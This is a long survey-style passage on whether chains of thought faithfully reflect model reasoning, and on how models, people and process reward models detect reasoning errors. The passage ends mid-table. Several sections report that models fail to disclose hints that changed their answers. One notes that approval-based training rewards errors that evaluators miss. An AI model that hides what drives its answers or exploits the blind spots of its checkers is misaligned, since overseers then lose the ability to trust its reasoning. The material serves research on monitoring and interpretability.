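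In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that eleven models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of their initial responses, but said they had noticed one 99.4% of the time when asked afterwards. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The hint was still in the conversation when the follow-up question came, so a model could have found it then even if the hint had played no part in its first response. The responses behind the 20.7% figure also include some in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose.

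Telling the models in advance to report any hints raised the rate at which they did so to 100% in the main experiment. But when they were given the same instruction and a question with no hint, they falsely reported one 68.2% of the time.

Researchers can also place the hint in the chain and check whether the model later reports its effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does this with thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln". The inserted thoughts changed the models' answers, which shows that the text of a chain can strongly affect the answer. But DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible inserted thoughts only 35.3% of the time and extreme ones only 5.1%. A model's later explanation may therefore omit a cause that was written in its own chain.

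### How far the rate depends on the definition

DeepSeek-R1's results depend heavily on the method. The rates below are how often its reasoning acknowledged a hint in the question.

| Study | Cases counted | How the study identified an acknowledgement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hint influenced the answer | Judgement by a model | 39% |
| Young | Answer switched to the hinted one | Search for phrases | 91.6% |
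| Young | Answer switched to the hinted one | Search for phrases, then three models | 94.8% |
| Young | Answer switched to the hinted one | Judgement by Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Mehta | All questions with a hint | Search for phrases | 32.3% |

The studies used different graders, but Young's hints were also more explicit than Chen's, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between them. Three of the rates, however, come from different graders scoring the same responses, and they differ by 20 percentage points.

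Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue design measures the wrong thing, because a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A chain is a short text about a computation with many parallel parts, so it has to leave things out. They tested three small models, and the cue design classified at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful in every setting. But when they replaced those chains with dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model, which means those answers had depended on the chains.

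They then measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Let x be the plain question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the chain that the model writes for x, and cₕ the chain that it writes for xₕ. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect of the hint, the researchers added it to the question but kept the chain the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but kept the chain the model had written with the hint present. When the hint came from a professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tests. The hint had therefore changed answers by changing the chains, even though the chains did not mention it.

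Such a chain helps produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the professor's opinion biased the argument, which may be the one thing the reader needs to know.

Another of their measures is less convincing. They drew many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They take the rise with k as a sign that the chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance of at least one mention always rises with more attempts. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, while a 0.5% chance per chain gives only 8%. Different per-chain rates can therefore explain why the curve rose steeply for one kind of hint and stayed nearly flat for others. A user normally sees one chain, which in these examples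 would mention the hint 13% or 0.5% of the time.

Their grader also had trouble recognising mentions. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. High agreement is easy to reach when most chains contain no mention. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test using only chains that did not contain the words of the hint, and their conclusion held.

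The definition of faithfulness also affects which chains look unfaithful. By Lanham's scores, a model relies least on its chain when the question is easy for it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* instead measures how much the model draws on earlier text that the stated logic of a step does not need. By that measure, unfaithfulness is consistently associated with greater uncertainty about what to write next.

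### How training can teach a model to skip its steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how a model comes to ignore its chain. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. Each example had a problem, one reasoning step and a solution:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

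In some training examples, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the solution. They also corrupted some of the problems. To test a trained model, they changed the number in its reasoning step. If the 18 becomes 50, a model that follows its step answers 50 − 19 = 31, while a model that skips the step and works from the problem still answers 96.

When few reasoning steps were corrupt, the models followed their steps. They began to skip them once the share of corrupt steps passed a threshold, which also depended on how many problems were corrupt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules. Following the step takes one operation and skipping it takes two, so training favours following until the steps become too unreliable. At moderate levels of corruption, a single model first followed its steps, then mixed the two methods, and finally skipped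 the steps.

The experiment suggests that false positives in training data, meaning examples with a corrupt step but a correct solution, could teach a model to disregard its own reasoning. The networks had only three layers and the chains only one step, so this is a possible mechanism and not evidence of what happens in large language models.

### What an unfaithful chain is still good for

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain to count as a faithful explanation. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that changing one would affect the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the steps, and not on something else that the steps disguise. The chain must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound.

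They treat soundness inconsistently, calling it "not a strict requirement" because a model's actual reasoning can be bad, but then describing the four conditions as jointly necessary. Soundness and faithfulness are better treated as separate questions, as the chains on 16/64 illustrate.

A later version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that a chain alone is not enough to explain a model's decision, and that many researchers assume otherwise. For its survey, GPT-4o classified excerpts from 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and 21.7% of the papers relied on the chain as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among 35 papers on medical AI in the survey, 14 did so. The earlier version had reported a similar overall figure of 24.4%.

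METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) responds to the earlier findings. METR accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain at face value, but calls consistent faithfulness a very high standard that most safety analyses may not need. It suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad the model uses for memory and planning, rather than an account of its reasoning. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there. Lanham's results on algebra and school science fit this view, since the model relied on its chain much more for the harder problems.

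The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also think chains are useful for communication and monitoring, and they accept that hard tasks may force a model to use its written steps. METR asks whether a chain contains enough information for a particular purpose, while Barez and colleagues ask whether it explains the decision. For example, a chain may reveal a model's plan but omit the hint that led the model to adopt it.

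Checking a chain of reasoning can show only whether the written steps are correct. That is enough for a self-contained proof, but not when the reader treats the chain as an explanation of why the model made its decision.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar training cases, but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check each line of the explanation and find good support for this diagnosis, but still not know whether the model will apply the same medicine to the next patient, who may resemble the wrong training case. To find out what drives the diagnosis, the doctor would need to change details of the case and see which ones alter the answer.

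Faithfulness also affects whether correcting a step is useful. If the model doesn't use its written steps to reach the answer, correcting one improves the text but doesn't change the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 that having the model answer subquestions separately made its answers depend more on the written reasoning.

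## Tests of whether models and people can find the error

A checker makes a chain more reliable only if it rejects a larger share of wrong steps than of sound ones. Researchers measure these shares by giving a checker a finished chain and asking whether it contains an error, and often which step went wrong first. In 2023, leading models were bad at finding mistakes that untrained people spotted easily. Newer models catch most contradictions, but both they and human readers often overlook a missing step.

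### Self-correction without feedback

Two research groups reported in 2023 that models solved more problems when they reviewed their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced these gains to the use of an answer key during the review. In the earlier experiments, a program compared each answer with the key and ended the review once the answer was right. Because the model could change only wrong answers, its score could not fall.

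Huang and colleagues then repeated the test without the answer key. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
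| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |

When asked to review its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them. After one review, Llama 2 scored 58.0% on GSM8K with a prompt to verify its answer and explain, compared with 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems. None of the prompts raised a model's score above that of its first answers.

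Criticism from other copies of the same model did not help much either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their solutions to GSM8K problems for two rounds. Together, the copies wrote nine responses per problem and got 83.0% right. A majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2% right, so the debate's advantage over a single answer probably came from the extra attempts.

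These models predate the use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to revise their chains of thought. Tsui later found little or no self-correction blind spot in reasoning models.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it cannot find the mistake or because it cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023). They collected 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, such as sorting words and evaluating arithmetic expressions, and marked the first mistake in each. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise labelled each chain, and these labellers agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not subtle.

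In one chain, the model had to alphabetize the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It correctly worked out that "credulity" comes first and "hypochlorite" second, and that "phone" comes before "ponderosa". Its fourth step then left out "hypochlorite", giving the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", but the final answer listed all four words in the right order.

GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the mistakes. When it judged each step with a yes or no, it correctly identified the step with the mistake, or reported that there was none, in 52.9% of the chains. Letting it reason before each verdict raised its accuracy from 65% to 91% on a task that involved tracking objects as people swapped them, but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

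Tyen and colleagues suggest that more elaborate checking gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound chain of 12 steps has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of passing. In a flawed chain, a false alarm before the real mistake also makes the checker report the wrong location.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, Tyen and colleagues told it where the mistake was. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen step. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

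| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

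When given the true location of the error, the model fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as when given a random location, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. The overall effect also depends on the starting accuracy, because the model can change right answers to wrong ones. At the rates measured on the object-tracking task, an accuracy of 50% would rise to 69%, but an accuracy of 99% would fall to 93%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%.

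Tyen and colleagues also simulated checkers that were sometimes wrong about the location of the error. On most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the checker was right 60% to 70% of the time, a higher accuracy than GPT-4 had reached. They also trained a small classifier on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. It beat PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%.

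### Benchmarks for the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) made error-finding a standard test. It contains 3,400 human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems, and a checker must name the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. Half of the solutions end in the right answer, but 521 of these 1,700 still contain a wrong step. The share is 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another collection of very hard problems.

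The score combines two rates. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that accepts every solution scores zero because it finds none of the errors. One that finds 60% of the errors and accepts 90% of the sound solutions scores 72%.

When the test came out, process reward models, which are trained to score each step, did poorly on the harder problems. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), they often did worse than general models that were only prompted to criticise each step. The best openly available model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o but worse than the reasoning model o1-mini.

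Process reward models have since improved. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared such models and found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the benefit of a large additional set of step labels, was the best overall. A model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GSM8K, the easiest part. Its best checker, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 87%. It located the first error in 80.7% of the flawed solutions and accepted 95.3% of the sound ones. When the same model judged each solution as a whole, it found just as many errors but accepted only 79.3% of the sound solutions. The comparison did not include the leading models of 2026, which may well do better.

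*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder test that uses leading models' solutions to open-ended questions from recent mathematical olympiads. It also counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, whereas the running-sum task counted only new mistakes. This stricter rule therefore shows which lines a reader can rely on. To apply it, a checker has to work out which steps depend on the first error, even if each follows correctly from the one before.

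*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports tests in which models could not reliably locate the first error in a student's solution, even when they were given the correct solution.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

To repair a chain, a system has to go back to the step where the mistake began. A checker that reads forward and stops at the first step it rejects may stop after that point. Wang and colleagues give a medical example, a chain about what damages the pancreatic islet cells of a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe genetic risk factors and immune cells. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug.

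GoV, a checker that reads the steps in order, flagged step 5. Rewriting that step would remove the absurd phrase but leave the claim in step 2, which does not follow from the facts of the case. A perfect checker would have stopped at step 2. This happens because real checkers pass a wrong step that sounds plausible, and flag an error only when a later step makes the consequences obvious.

Wang and colleagues therefore use later steps as evidence about earlier ones. In their method, PRO, a model judges whether each step follows from the text before it and whether the next step can build on it. If a step follows from the earlier text but the next step can't build on it, the model splits that part of the chain into smaller units and checks again. It then selects up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

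The test of PRO used 225 sound medical chains and 225 copies with a planted error. The table gives the percentage of flawed chains in which each method found the planted error and the percentage of sound chains it accepted.

| Model used for checking | Errors found, GoV | Errors found, PRO | Sound chains accepted, GoV | Sound chains accepted, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6 | 40.0 | 81.8 | 71.1 |
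| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9 | 38.2 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4 | 27.1 | 88.4 | 86.7 |

PRO found more of the errors with every model, but it also raised more false alarms, rejecting more than half of the sound chains with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its advantage was clearer on an artificial addition task, where Wang and colleagues could vary how far an error spread. PRO scored slightly lower than GoV on the smallest problems (98% against 99%) but higher on the largest (57% against 47%).

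### Readers who like the conclusion

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and models notice different kinds of error. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. For each scenario, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote a chain of reasoning that led to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Another model and two people confirmed that these chains contained no errors.

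The researchers left some chains unaltered and put one of three types of error into the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the argument needed. For a contradiction, they reversed one sentence's claim so that it conflicted with the rest. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. Then 800 people each read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The table gives the percentage who said yes. A verdict is right if it matches the dataset's label, which reflects the majority view of its annotators.

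| Chain | All readers | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

Readers noticed omissions much less often than the other errors. A contradiction or an invented detail appears on the page, but to notice an omission the reader has to think of what should have been there. Some readers may also have filled in the missing sentence themselves and thought it too obvious to need stating, which would mean they applied a looser standard rather than overlooked an error.

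Readers reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, even in clean chains. The gap between how often they reported errors in flawed and clean chains changed much less. For contradictions it was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one, and for omissions it was 27 and 21. Accepting a verdict seems to make readers less willing to report any error, but not much worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Some reports of errors in clean chains with wrong verdicts may not be false alarms, because rejecting a conclusion gives readers some reason to doubt the argument for it.

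Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, using cautious words such as "might" in some and confident ones such as "clearly" in others, without changing the content. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the cautious chains, 47.0% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone barely changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as people who read chains without errors (3.23). Those who noticed an error rated it at 1.99. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, or people who distrusted the system from the start may have read more critically. Park and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often readers missed an omission and still relied on the system: 27.5% in the main text and 35% to 42% in an appendix.

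### The same omissions, missed again and again

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations, but only 30–68% of omissions.

The researchers then ran a checker on 50 chains for each kind of error, five times per chain. It identified contradictions in every run, hallucinations in 95.6% of runs and omissions in 28.4%. It caught only 42% of the omissions in at least one of the five runs. No model had caught every contradiction in the full set, so the 50 used here may have been easier to catch.

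The checker's misses were mostly consistent, although Park and colleagues describe its detection of omissions as unstable. If each run had an independent 28.4% chance of catching a given omission, five runs would catch it at least once 81% of the time (1 − 0.716⁵). The actual figure was 42%. The checker missed 29 of the 50 omissions every time and caught the other 21 in about two-thirds of the runs. Because these errors are correlated, running the same check more often does little to expose them.

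Changing the instructions helped much more. Park and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked a general question about errors, the second defined the three kinds of error, and the third also told the model to look for a missing premise. The table shows the percentage of chains in which the model reported an error.

| Instructions | Clean chains (false alarms) | Omissions | Contradictions | Hallucinations |
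|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| With definitions | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| With definitions and a search for missing premises | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Given the definitions, the model detected more than twice as many omissions without raising more false alarms. When told to search for missing premises, it caught another 11% of omissions but rejected half of the error-free chains and missed more of the other errors.

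By the earlier formula for an imperfect checker, checking with the general question multiplies the odds that an accepted chain has an omission by 0.69/0.80, or 0.86, so it achieves little. The definitions lower this factor to 0.26. The search for missing premises lowers it only slightly further, to 0.20, and wrongly rejects much more work. An operator also has to know which kind of error to define, and may not expect the one that matters.

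It is unclear how often models leave out steps unprompted. Park and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, found omissions in 56–68% of the chains that the six models wrote for 200 scenarios. But in a smaller test with the same definitions, GPT-5.2's own chains had an error rate of only 23% for all kinds of error combined. Under its instructions, the judge reported errors in 20% of clean chains, so many of the reported errors may not have been real.

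### Long chains

The moral arguments were short, whereas a reasoning model may write dozens or hundreds of steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of such models, who read a long chain containing errors and tried to find them. Several found the chain too long and repetitive to follow. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises because the model kept changing direction and revising earlier claims. Some searched the web to check individual statements. Nine people are too few to show how common these problems are, and the survey did not measure how many errors the participants missed.

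Models also struggle to find errors in long chains. Chen and colleagues had people label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 chains, including mistakes that the model later corrected. GPT-5 found 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. With another prompt that the researchers adapted from a test of whole sections, it found only 4% of the wrong sentences.

Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, combines web searches with a program that checks logic. It found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers accept the false alarms because checking a short list of suspicious sentences takes less work than searching the whole chain.

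ReasonDiag also draws a diagram of how the steps depend on one another. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, though this measures their impressions, not how accurately they found errors. One of them examined a chain about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model had introduced some statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure", but later steps repeated them as established facts without new evidence.

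Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models on human approval made it harder for evaluators to recognise the models' wrong answers. Such training rewards any answer that an evaluator accepts, including a wrong one with a convincing explanation, so it can favour the errors that evaluators tend to miss. Rewriting a step until it passes a checker similarly favours the errors that the checker misses.

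### Checks that do not ask for a verdict

If a model repeatedly overlooks the same error, disagreement between several chains for the same question may reveal it. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) describes a question about an actor's nationality that a model answered with "American" four times and "Canadian" once. The majority was wrong, but the chains also gave conflicting information about who the actor was. Across 45 sets of answers from GPT-3.5-era models, comparing the chains predicted wrong answers better than counting matching answers did, improving F1 by an average of 5.1%. This method can signal that an answer may be wrong, but it does not identify the wrong step.

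Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined the computation behind each reasoning step instead of its text. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which imitate the original parts but use only a few features at a time. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication. For each step, the researchers made a graph of which features influenced the output and how they were connected. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and the strength of their influence.

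The table shows the percentage of the time each method would rank a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the share of right steps that the graph method would flag if it were set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Graph | Best other method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79 |
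| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80 |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its internal activity. None had a model read and judge the step, so the comparison does not show whether the graph reveals anything that reading the step would not.

The graph can also suggest why a step went wrong. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and got 105. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues switched this feature off and let the model continue, it added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the correct answer, 147. They report this as a case study and do not offer a general method of repair.

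The patterns differed between tasks. A classifier trained only on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, little better than guessing, although one trained on all three tasks scored 71%. The method also requires access to the model's internals and, according to Zhao and colleagues, too much computation to be practical.

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, treat the truth of each step as a hidden variable. Let x be the question, z the chain and y the correct answer, and let v be a list that labels every step true or false. They look for the list that maximises

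P(v, y | x, z) = P(v | x, z) × P(y | x, z, v)

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels, and the second is the probability it assigns to the correct answer given those labels. If a false step leads away from the answer, labelling it false should make the correct answer more likely. A chain of 13 steps has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible lists of labels, so a program starts from a good guess and changes one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the probability and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it avoid stopping at a list that no single change can improve.

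Kim and colleagues tested four models with three to eight billion parameters. The table gives the range across these models in the share of steps labeled correctly. Random labels would be right half the time.

| Test | Search | Best result from asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic with invented words) | 0.91–0.96 | 0.54–0.69 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.84–0.94 | 0.51–0.70 |
| GSM8K | 0.61–0.75 | 0.57–0.70 |

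The search did worst on mathematics. In the other two tests, adding "not" corrects a false statement, but a wrong calculation has to be redone before the model can judge what follows from it.

The search also needs the correct answer, which a user normally does not have. Kim and colleagues therefore trained models to predict the search's labels without the answer. On ProntoQA, the trained eight-billion-parameter model labelled about 96% of the steps correctly. When it reversed the statements it had labelled false, its accuracy on the final questions rose from 54% to 87% for short chains and from 52% to 81% for longer ones.

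Most of the errors in these experiments were artificial. When Kim and colleagues used the trained checker to help models revise their own chains, answers improved less than error detection did. The method may also work less well on errors that do not affect the answer. If a chain calls 25% one fifth but then correctly multiplies by 0.25, labelling the statement false barely raises the probability of the right answer. The search then has to rely mainly on the probability the model assigns to the label, which is close to asking the model whether the statement is true.

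## Training on the final answer compared with training on each step

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to filter the chains a model has already written and to train the model itself. In training, they can base the reward on the final answer alone, which is called outcome supervision, or on each step, which is called process supervision.

Suppose a garden is 3 metres wide and twice as long. Fencing costs 5 dollars a metre, and the owner has a voucher for 10 dollars off. A model works out the cost in five steps.

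| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The length is 2 × 3 = 6 metres. | – | Right |
| 2. The fence runs all the way round, so its length is the perimeter. | – | Right |
| 3. The perimeter is 3 × 6 = 18 metres. | – | Wrong |
| 4. The fencing costs 18 × 5 = 90 dollars. | – | – |
| 5. With the voucher, the owner pays 90 − 10 = 80 dollars. | Right | – |

Step 3 multiplies the sides, which gives the area instead of the perimeter. The perimeter is 2 × (3 + 6), which also happens to be 18, so the answer is right. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution and makes the model more likely to multiply the sides next time. In a garden of 4 by 8 metres, the same mistake gives 32 instead of 24, so outcome supervision penalises all five steps, including the first two, which are correct. Process supervision marks step 3 as the error in both gardens. This version of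 it doesn't label the later steps, because they build on a mistake.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion parameters. In the outcome version, the model was given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those with the right final answer, over several rounds. In the process version, it learned to imitate full solutions that people had written for the same problems.

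At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model, which is trained to score solutions, chose among them. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be right. The process reward model learned from human verdicts on the steps of 1,560 solutions. To measure hidden errors, raters read each system's solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly. The table gives error rates in percent.

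| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer scores, but the models trained on final answers made more reasoning errors in solutions that reached the right answer. The exact rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the first system, both raters saw an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. An error could be as small as garbled wording. One solution worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and correctly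 doubled the 6 for two days.

Outcome training may not have caused the whole gap. When Uesato and colleagues added it to the model that had already imitated human solutions, the rate of wrong steps behind right answers rose only slightly, from 11.4% to 12.1%. The other model had seen only five human solutions, so it may have reasoned worse mainly because it had fewer good examples.

The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human verdicts on the steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training the solver on the reward model's scores instead of on final answers reduced the share of correct answers reached through wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead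 to correct answers.

### 800,000 labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection, and people marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress). For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

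The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong answer but scored highly under their current process reward model, since each contained an error the model had missed. In a simulation, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as it was with randomly chosen solutions. It also left PRM800K with few examples of right answers reached through a wrong step.

The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If the five garden steps received 0.99, 0.97, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, the solution would score about 0.08. The reward model scored 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. This was more accurate than majority voting or an outcome reward model, and the gap grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from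 recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, its accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained three small reward models on the same solutions with different labels, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The first was trained on the large model's labels for each step, the second on its label for the whole solution, and the third only on whether the final answer matched the key. Labels for each step worked best, and the large model's labels for whole solutions worked better than the answer key. Step labels therefore help both by exposing false positives, which pass a check against the answer key, and by showing where a flawed solution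 went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues think that Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer scores for the two methods because they had too few step labels for the advantage of training on each step to appear. In their own study, Lightman and colleagues judged the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not count hidden errors. They also did not use the reward models to train the solver.

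### Step labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated the worth of a step from what happens after it. A model takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. If k of N continuations reach the known answer, there are two ways to label the step:

soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

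The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step. When they trained Mistral 7B with a reward after each step, its score rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model raised the scores to only 81.8% and 31.3%.

The researchers checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. A hard label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and more continuations give a model more chances to recover from a wrong step or reach the answer by luck. If a continuation from a wrong step succeeds 20% of the time, the hard label will wrongly mark that step as correct 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% of the time with eight.

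The third step of the garden solution would get a perfect label because 18 metres is the right length, so nearly every continuation would reach 80 dollars. The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems, where a correct step may get a low label because the model can't finish the solution from there.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how these mistakes affected reward models built by the Qwen team at Alibaba. They argue that continuations measure how likely a step is to lead to a right answer, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the step itself is correct. The table compares three sources of labels on ProcessBench, the error-finding test. The last column gives the percentage of right answers when the reward model chooses among eight solutions.

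| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
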